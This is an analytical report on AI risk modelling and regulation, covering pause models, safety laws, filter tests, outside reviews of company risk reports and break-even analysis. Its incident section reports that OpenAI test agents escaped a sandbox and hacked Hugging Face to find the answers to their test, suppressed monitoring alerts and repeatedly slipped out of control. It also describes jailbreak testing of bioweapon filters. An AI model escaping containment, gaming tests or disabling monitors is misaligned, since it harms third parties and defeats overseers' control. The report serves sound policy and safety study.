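Slowing down does not reduce every kind of hazard. Operating hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up for as long as the system runs. Advancing hazard comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom called these state risk and step risk.)

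Suppose a system has an operating hazard of 0.02 a month and advancing to its successor adds 0.10 in total. If the advance takes 12 months, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.02 + 0.10, or 0.34, and the probability of catastrophe is 29%. If it takes 24 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.58 and the probability is 44%. Taking longer increases the risk because the company runs the same system for another year and the advance still adds 0.10.

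The slower path is safer only if safety research done in the extra time lowers the average hazard enough to offset the longer exposure, which in this example means by more than 41%. Similarly, a complete pause stops the advancing hazard while it lasts, but the current system's operating hazard continues, so waiting adds little risk when systems are weak and a lot when they are dangerous.

The distinction assumes that speed does not affect how dangerous each step is. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, for instance because a company skips tests, slowing down also reduces the advancing hazard, and the case for it is stronger.

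### Gan's model

The economist Li Gan built both kinds of hazard into a model of an AI company. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise a cap on monthly hazard and a limit on delay at the same time. The company divides its compute among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. In Gan's main scenario, three equations describe what follows:

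capability gained per month = φ(F) × √(x × K)

safety knowledge gained per month = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × capability gained per month] × e^(−S)

In the first equation, F is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff because better AI speeds up AI research.

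The second equation describes S, the stock of safety knowledge. Safety research receives a share s of compute, normally 5%, and its productivity a has a standard value of 1. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns by studying systems already in use. The other half depends on s with diminishing returns, so moving all compute to safety research multiplies s by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.7.

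In the third equation, h(F) is the operating hazard and k(F) is the advancing hazard per unit of capability, both before any protection. Knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves both, and what researchers learn from early systems continues to reduce the hazards of later ones.

At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research. The company takes about 15 months to get halfway from 0 to 1 and three more to finish. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the second half of that range, so that share falls in the last three months. The hazard starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20, a rate that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe if it held for a month.

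### Fitting productivity to a judgment

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, so Gan worked backwards from the 40% risk in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan treated the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the very start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its normal rate and the company's compute not growing, then calculated how productive the research would have to be for the risk to fall from 75% to 40%.

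The answer is that each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months then leave 35.6% of it:

1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 = 0.511

The 0.018 is the operating hazard of the weak initial system during the pause. The 40% is therefore an input to Gan's model, and its reappearance in the output is not evidence that a safety-case regime would work.

Treating the regime as an early pause is also questionable. Lifland and colleagues favoured safety cases partly because these would slow development late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Under Gan's equations, if the year's pause began in month 15, research would have to remove about 30% of later hazard each month to reach the same 40%.

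Another problem is that Gan's fit attributes the whole improvement to time spent on research, which would make the fitted productivity too high. The cap is also supposed to encourage companies to choose safer designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw ones that misbehave. If these other measures alone cut the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.84, research would need only about half of Gan's fitted productivity to achieve the rest of the reduction.

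### Seventeen months of research in a thirty-month limit

Gan limits the delay to 12 months because Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers are only four to eight months behind, but much of their progress comes from copying American systems and methods. The takeoff can therefore last at most 30 months (18 + 12).

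Gan caps the combined hazard of three companies at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month each. Without safety knowledge, the final system would have an operating hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. The company needs enough knowledge to divide the hazard by 57, a stock of ln(57), or about 4.05. If it uses all its compute for safety research, it gains 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 4.05 / 0.236, or 17.2, months.

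That fits within 30 months, but the result depends heavily on productivity. The table keeps the danger of each system fixed and changes only how much researchers learn:

| Productivity relative to the fitted value | Minimum months of safety research |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 17.2 |
| 0.75 | 22.9 |
| 0.57 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 34.4 |
| 0.25 | 69 |

No rule can satisfy both conditions below 0.57. Even at 0.57, the company would have to spend all 30 months on safety and develop nothing.

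Gan then looks for a policy that leaves time for development. The company first puts all its compute into safety research for a year. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the other seven-eighths for safety research. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69.

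At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. Gan compares this with the 75% at full speed, but that figure assumes the standard productivity. At 0.69, the full-speed risk for the same systems would be about 88%. Customers get no AI services until the takeoff ends at month 30. They lose all the value of the first two years but only 13% of the value over five years, because AI is much better and more plentiful in the later years. The calculation leaves out the chance that a catastrophe ends the services.

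A regulator who is confident that research is more productive can choose a cheaper policy:

| Policy | Productivity needed | Risk at the fitted productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute on safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

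The last policy breaks the risk cap at the fitted productivity. The first policy is safe and gives up fairly little over five years, but only if lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. If half the knowledge becomes useless during the takeoff, the first policy also breaks the cap at the fitted productivity.

The cap itself provides little protection against a long run of risky months. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The policies in the table do much better because their hazard stays far below the cap for most of the period. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the total probability directly.

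### What happens when research is less productive

If research is less productive than expected, a cap on hazard causes a longer delay, because companies have to wait until they know enough. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the cap finishes 12 months late at the fitted productivity, 25 months late at half of it and 52 months late at a quarter. Under a rule that fixes shares of compute, the delay is the same whatever researchers learn, and the risk changes instead.

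If safety research achieves nothing, some of these rules raise the probability of catastrophe. Minimum shares of compute that stretch the takeoff from 18 to 30 months raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems run for longer. Forcing companies to do research with old AI systems raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the operating hazard is highest.

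A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it. The company's compute quadruples during the pause, so the company later spends less time at each dangerous level. This benefit disappears if advancing faster makes each step more dangerous, which seems likely enough that a regulator shouldn't rely on it.

Gan also tried ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum compute shares lowered the probability of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The cap's effect ranged from lowering it by 74 points to raising it by 24. Delay that comes late, as it tends to under a cap, worked well when safety research became more productive as AI or compute grew, or when the danger continued after the takeoff.

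Whether a pause should come early or late depends on the same assumptions. In the main scenario, an extra month of research at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, and after month 15.9 an extra month adds more to the hazard than it removes. Pausing for a year at the start and moving the capability researchers' compute to safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

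That supports pausing early, while Lifland and colleagues prefer slowing down late. To see what would favour waiting, Gan assumed that safety research became three times as productive over the takeoff and that half of early knowledge lost its value. With both changes, the best time to start the pause moved to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowered the risk only slightly, to 27% instead of 30%. Either change alone made almost no difference.

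### Competitors

Gan's main model has one company, which obeys the rule. Suppose instead that three companies contribute equally to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a rule that removes 63% of a company's hazard applies to only one of them. The total falls to 1.094, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 67%, compared with 40% if the rule applied to all three. If the other two companies take advantage of the rule to race ahead and their hazard rises by 32%, the increase cancels the benefit. This is the coverage problem from the basic formula, made worse because one uncovered company could cause the catastrophe for everybody.

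Some rules give competitors less reason to race. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the results of their mandatory safety research. A company that secretly used the compute for that research to improve its AI would then supply all the compute itself but share the benefit with every rival. A cap that applies to all companies could also let them agree on safer but less efficient methods that each might be unwilling to adopt alone.

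Foreign competitors are outside the regulator's reach. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a leading country and a rival six months behind, which initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

When the rival keeps racing, some domestic rules lower the leader's risk but raise the world's. In Gan's example, a monthly cap and a ban on new AI systems in research both have this effect. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, so the rival can catch up while both have very dangerous systems. A regulator who modelled only domestic companies would count these two rules as successes. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

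An agreement between the two countries would avoid this, but each would need to detect cheating in time to respond. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In the example, the time the rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.9 months, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefit to at least one side.

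| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

These results depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so the exact durations in months are not very informative. But the example shows why a five-year pause, which the AI Futures Project has proposed and which is longer than any in the table, would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute as it went on.

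### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a real case from November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gives better security and alignment as the main reasons for the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

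*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The effect is small because Anthropic is not stopping its other research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods to use when the training run starts, and they can improve existing models in other ways. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses the same weakness in a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit how far pretraining may go. That limit would not account for advances made outside pretraining.

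Other measures do more in these models:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same milestones |
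| Cap of 15% on the share of compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to an explosive acceleration in AI progress |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposed the 60-day wait for legislation. The figures for both are Lifland's and assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the takeoff. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found similar delays to superintelligence, of 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for the 60-day wait. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their results check the calculation but not the model. The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which Larsen and Dean (2026) say they think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

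All these figures measure delay, not reductions in risk. At Gan's fitted productivity, two or three more days of ordinary safety research would remove less than 1% of later hazard. If Anthropic's delay reduces risk substantially, it will be because of what the company does with the six weeks, such as securing its models against theft. The forecast of 2 to 3 days does not measure the effect of such work.

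### The case against and the case for

The main objection to these models is that almost all their important numbers are judgments. The 75%, 40%, 18-month and 12-month figures all come from one group's example, and Gan chose the shapes of the hazard and learning curves. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but think it is less clear how much such automation would speed up AI or create severe risks. If there is no sudden takeoff, a rule designed for one may delay useful AI for little benefit.

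Whether or not assessors can measure the risk, the 40% also assumes that the safety-case regime works. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the AI Futures Project itself, argues that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects commercial pressure to lead assessors to approve dangerous models, so companies would carry on as before with official approval. In the August proposal, the group had called a well-run version of this regime its best guess at the ideal one, but warned that it would be hard to run well. If Westover is right, a realistic version would leave the risk well above 40%, and fitting research productivity to 40% would make safety research look more effective than it is.

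Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, reasoning that a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. This assumption favours any policy that gets through the takeoff safely. The model represents safety knowledge as a single quantity that reduces every hazard by the same proportion, but a method for detecting deception might work well on one kind of system and fail completely on the next.

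The best argument for these models is that some of their conclusions don't depend on the parameter values. If safety research might achieve almost nothing, a regulator can't guarantee both a strict cap on hazard and a short delay. Slowing down without learning anything also makes operating hazard build up for longer. People who debate a pause without a model can easily miss both points. The equations also show which disagreements matter. For example, someone who wants an early pause and someone who wants a late one may agree about the danger and disagree only about whether today's safety research will still be useful on much stronger systems.

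The models also show what researchers would need to measure, and how precisely. In Gan's scenario, no policy can keep both promises if a month of ordinary safety research removes less than 4.8% of later hazard, but at least one can if the research removes 5.8% or more. No experiment has yet measured this percentage.

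## What has been measured about AI safety requirements

Governments began regulating advanced AI before such measurements were available. There is now some evidence on the coverage and efficacy of their rules and on compliance with them, but little of it concerns harm itself.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. Developers who sign it agree to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are. It also accepts qualitative estimates, so one company might submit a probability distribution while another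 submits only a rating of "low".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report the most serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties with a shorter deadline for reports.

| Law | Main duties | In force | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
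| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | New York's attorney general |

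AI safety requirements are mostly process standards, so they don't give an analyst a failure probability to enter in an event tree. California's SB 53 sets no cap on the chance of a catastrophe and no minimum performance for any safeguard. Developers choose their own limits, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't keep to those limits.

### Published policy and actual practice

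The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent assessment of what developers do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the grades ran from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

An analyst can't use these grades as the compliance term in the formula for residual risk. The experts applied their own standards of good practice, so Anthropic's score of 2.66 on a scale that goes up to 4.3 doesn't mean it does 62% of what any law requires. They also had to rely on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. These sources are good evidence of what companies have promised, but much weaker evidence of whether they keep those promises.

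According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approach certain danger levels. This matters for SB 53 because the law holds each developer to its own framework. If a company replaced a framework that would cut risk by 40% with one that would cut it by 10%, an inspector could find perfect compliance both times, even though efficacy had fallen by three-quarters.

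Practice can also fall short of policy by accident. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors over about eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised one of its past risk ratings, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post.

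The gap may have done no harm, since few contractors probably wanted a biological weapon. But anyone modelling the filters from Anthropic's published policy would have assumed they covered this traffic. The experts behind the index couldn't have known about the gap either, because they stopped collecting evidence two months before the disclosure.

### How well safeguards work in tests

Researchers have tested filters of this kind more thoroughly than most other AI safeguards. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers sent a model 10,000 machine-written messages designed to trick it into giving dangerous information. The messages succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them, a 95% reduction. The filters also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised the cost of running it by about 24%.

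The 95% applies to a single message, and someone who wants the information can send many. If each message had an independent 4.4% chance of working, 59% of people who sent 20 messages would get an answer. Almost everyone would get one without the filters, so the filters would stop 41% of these people, not 95%. Real attempts aren't independent. The filters would stop fewer people if they learn from their failures, and more if the company bans them after a few suspicious messages.

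Denying someone an answer also does not necessarily prevent an attack. In the earlier invented example of criminal groups, AI raised yearly damage from $10 million to $21.6 million, so it accounted for 54% of the total. If filters denied AI to 41% of the groups, total damage would fall by 22%. If half of the denied groups then switched to an unprotected system, damage would fall by only 11%. A filter that blocks 95% of messages in an accurate test may therefore reduce damage by only 11%.

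In other tests, people searched for weaknesses themselves. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its filters. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and four got past the filters on all eight of Anthropic's questions. In January 2026 Anthropic described a test of a newer version, in which testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

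One success in 198,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.0005%, would be the wrong probability to enter in an event tree. As with a software fault, whoever finds the weakness can use it repeatedly and share it until the company fixes it.

Measuring how much work an attacker has to do may be more useful. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed ten minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The extra effort would surely discourage some attackers, but nobody has measured how many, so an analyst would have to ask experts to estimate this, as the epidemic forecasters did.

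None of these results measures the effect of a law. Anthropic introduced its filters months before SB 53 took effect, so most of their benefit belongs in the baseline, like the stability control that carmakers had already planned to install. SB 53 might still reduce risk by stopping companies from removing such filters later, but that effect would be hard to observe.

### An outside check on a company's risk report

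A cap on risk, or a rule that takes effect at some level of risk, requires someone to measure that risk. So far, AI companies mostly do this themselves. Anthropic publishes regular reports on several risks, including the risk that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety measures fall behind.

Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version read by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its private estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

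The figure of 1.97 is below two, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence that the true value is. If the standard error were 0.4, for example, there would be a 47% chance that the true value was above two. The exact wording matters because developers' safety policies tie precautions to thresholds. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

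METR, an outside reader, had found a different problem with the previous report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Critics of early reactor studies worried about the same kind of omission.

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In the main analysis, a composite of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR attributed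 roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, also a subjective estimate.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but both figures could be right. If half of the work became 12 times faster and the other half didn't change, the whole would take 54% as long, an overall speed-up of only 1.85 times. Putting the 12 into a model of AI progress would be the same kind of mistake as treating a filter's 95% as the cut in harm.

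Outsiders can't check most of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. The Lewis group could explain why the *Reactor Safety Study* had understated its margins of error because it could examine the study's trees and data. No independent group can do that with METR's estimate unless Anthropic releases the evidence or somebody compels it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

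The terms of these reviews vary a lot. For a shorter review of another part of the August report, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The company made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Earlier in the year, four developers took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated in that report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what it noted in the text. An outside review can therefore mean anything from reading one document to months of access to data and staff. A law that required "independent review" without defining it could have very different effects depending on which kind was meant.

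### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. To test its models' hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment with only one indirect connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that connection and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

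About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the agents and shut them out by itself, days before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

An analyst could draw this attack as an event tree with four barriers: the filters, the sandbox, OpenAI's monitoring and Hugging Face's own security. OpenAI had removed the filters, so even good test results for them would have been irrelevant. The sandbox and the monitoring both failed, and Hugging Face's security stopped the attack. Multiplying the failure rates of the sandbox and the monitoring would have been wrong, because a model skilled enough to escape from one may be skilled enough to evade the other. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress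 monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The state's lawyers later noted this in a lawsuit covered by KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but KQED found that it did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in. The reporting duty applies to incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Anyone who estimates the law's coverage by counting regulated companies would miss that it covered OpenAI but not this event.

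State officials used other powers. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena. California sued on 16 November under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It asks the court to impose penalties and order changes in how the company works.

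OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled yet on California's allegations. If California wins, the threat of similar suits could change developers' behaviour more than SB 53's reporting duty does, because it would apply to incidents that SB 53 leaves out.

### What incident counts can show

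According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number could be useful to a risk modeller because such events are common enough to count, as failed starts of diesel generators were, and probably share some causes with more serious accidents.

A modeller would need the number of tests to turn this count into a failure rate. Eighty failures would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 tests but 0.008% in a million. The modeller would also need to know what OpenAI counts as losing control, how serious each case was and how many cases its monitoring might have missed. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

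Comparing companies would be even harder. When KQED reported on the break-in, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Other developers may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or kept them secret. A ranking based on disclosed incidents would penalise the most open companies.

Reporting laws should eventually improve the data, but at first they could make trends misleading. Suppose incidents fall from 100 a year to 50, while the share that companies report rises from 10% to 60%. Reports would triple from 10 to 30 even though incidents had halved. To correct for this, regulators would need to estimate how many incidents go unreported, perhaps by inspecting the records of a random sample of tests.

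No published study identifies an effect of an AI safety law on harm. SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, and the European Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. There is also no reliable baseline, because nobody kept a consistent count of incidents before the laws applied.

Time alone won't solve the problem, because a comparison group is hard to find. A handful of companies build most of the leading models, and they generally sell them in both California and Europe. When the RAISE Act takes effect in New York, it will mostly apply to companies that already have to follow SB 53. By contrast, researchers studying American seat-belt laws could compare drivers in states with and without such a law.

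Companies also change their practices for reasons other than the law. In August, three months before California sued, OpenAI promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for monitoring. It also said it would slow the development of new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If its agents escape less often next year, a count of escapes couldn't show how much of the improvement came from those changes, the lawsuit or European enforcement.

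## Setting rules when their effect is uncertain

Regulators often have to decide on a rule before anyone can say how much it would reduce risk. One option is to calculate how large the reduction would have to be to justify the cost. This is called break-even analysis:

required proportional cut = yearly cost of the rule / (yearly probability of the event without the rule × loss if it happens)

Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

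| Yearly chance without the rule | Expected yearly loss | Required cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | 2% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | 20% |
| 0.01% | $100 million | 200% |

In the last row, even a perfect rule would cost twice as much as it saved. In the other rows, someone still has to judge whether the rule could achieve the required cut, and the basic formula for residual risk helps. If the rule covers half of the risk and firms do 80% of what it requires, the safeguard needs an efficacy of 50% to cut the risk by 20%. An engineer may be able to say whether a safeguard is likely to reach that level, even without a precise estimate.

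The required cut depends heavily on the baseline risk. If three advisers each defend a different row of the table and the regulator averages their probabilities, the baseline is 0.37% and the required cut is 5.4%. The most pessimistic adviser's estimate accounts for 90% of that average. The baseline also shrinks as rules accumulate. If the original risk is 0.1% and an earlier rule has already removed 60% of it, a new rule with the same cost has to remove half of the remaining risk to be worth it. Agencies that test each proposal against the original risk could therefore approve a set of rules that isn't worth its total cost.

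### Break-even analysis in American rulemaking

Circular A-4, guidance issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2003, recommends break-even analysis when a US agency can't quantify important benefits. OMB replaced it with a longer version in 2023. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 text. The White House list of memoranda shows no further change up to June 2026.

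More regulators now have to justify their rules to the White House. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires agencies that used to be independent, such as the NRC, to submit draft rules for central review. Courts have become more demanding too. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) describes a series of cases in which judges expected agencies to show that a rule does more good than harm. In one 2026 case, a Texas court struck down a merger-notification rule, partly because the Federal Trade Commission had not adequately shown that the rule's benefits bore a reasonable relationship to its costs. A break-even analysis might not satisfy such a court, because it calculates the benefits a rule would need to justify its costs without estimating the benefits it will have.

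When the Transportation Security Administration proposed a rule on aircraft security, it lacked the data to calculate the risk of a terrorist attack, so it did a break-even analysis of four attack scenarios. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, gave the analysis four out of five for its treatment of uncertainty and zero for empirical support. The agency had described earlier aircraft rules but offered no evidence that they had worked. Both grades seem fair, because break-even analysis makes an agency's uncertainty explicit but adds no evidence that the rule will have any effect.

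Other agencies describe the benefits only in words. The US Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) sets minimum cybersecurity requirements for American-flagged ships and for port and offshore facilities. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that the Coast Guard estimated the cost at about $139 million a year and said it could not quantify the benefits. Readers can still roughly calculate how much loss the rule must prevent to cover its cost. If cyberattacks would otherwise cause a $5 billion shipping disruption once a decade, the rule must prevent 28% of that loss. If such a disruption would happen only once a century, even preventing it entirely would not cover the cost.

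Break-even analysis can justify almost any rule if the assumed loss is large enough. With a loss of $100 trillion and a yearly chance of 0.1%, the $200 million rule needs to cut the risk by only 0.2%, and hardly anyone could prove that it would do less. A useless rule passes this test as easily as a good one, because the formula includes nothing about the rule except its cost. The formula also leaves out any harm the rule might do, such as pushing dangerous work to places without it. Even a 0.2% increase in risk from such effects would cancel the required cut.

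Agencies can make the test harder to pass by explaining which part of the risk model the rule would change and giving a range for each fraction in the formula. They can also compare alternative rules. Two rules that cost the same need the same cut in risk, so the regulator only has to decide which is more likely to achieve it.

### Limits on acceptable risk

A risk threshold, or cap on acceptable risk, avoids some of these problems because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance what each safeguard achieves. Somebody still has to estimate the risk that remains.

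In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare risk thresholds with the capability thresholds that AI companies already use. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards. Companies can test for an ability fairly directly, but risk is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many people would misuse the system and how well society could respond.

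Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept a 0.1% yearly chance of some catastrophe. A risk model estimates the chance at 0.05% for an AI system that can answer textbook questions in biology and 0.4% for one that can guide a beginner through laboratory work. The capability threshold then belongs between those two abilities, and the safeguards for the more capable system have to cut the risk by at least 75%. If the model is wrong and the true risk is 1.2%, the same safeguards leave 0.3%, three times the limit. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions but not settle them until the estimates are more reliable.

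They argue for risk thresholds partly because thresholds help a company treat different risks consistently. A company that sets separate capability limits for hacking and biology may accept much more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Choosing a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to measure a risk and then decide that it is acceptable. Finally, a risk threshold leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

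Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable risk estimates the biggest drawback of risk thresholds. Thresholds could make the estimates less reliable by rewarding companies for estimating low. One remedy they suggest is to ask different assessors about different steps towards an attack, such as acquiring a weapon and releasing it, so that no assessor estimates the total risk. They also accept that AI has too many uses for a developer to foresee every harm, so regulators have to specify which harms count.

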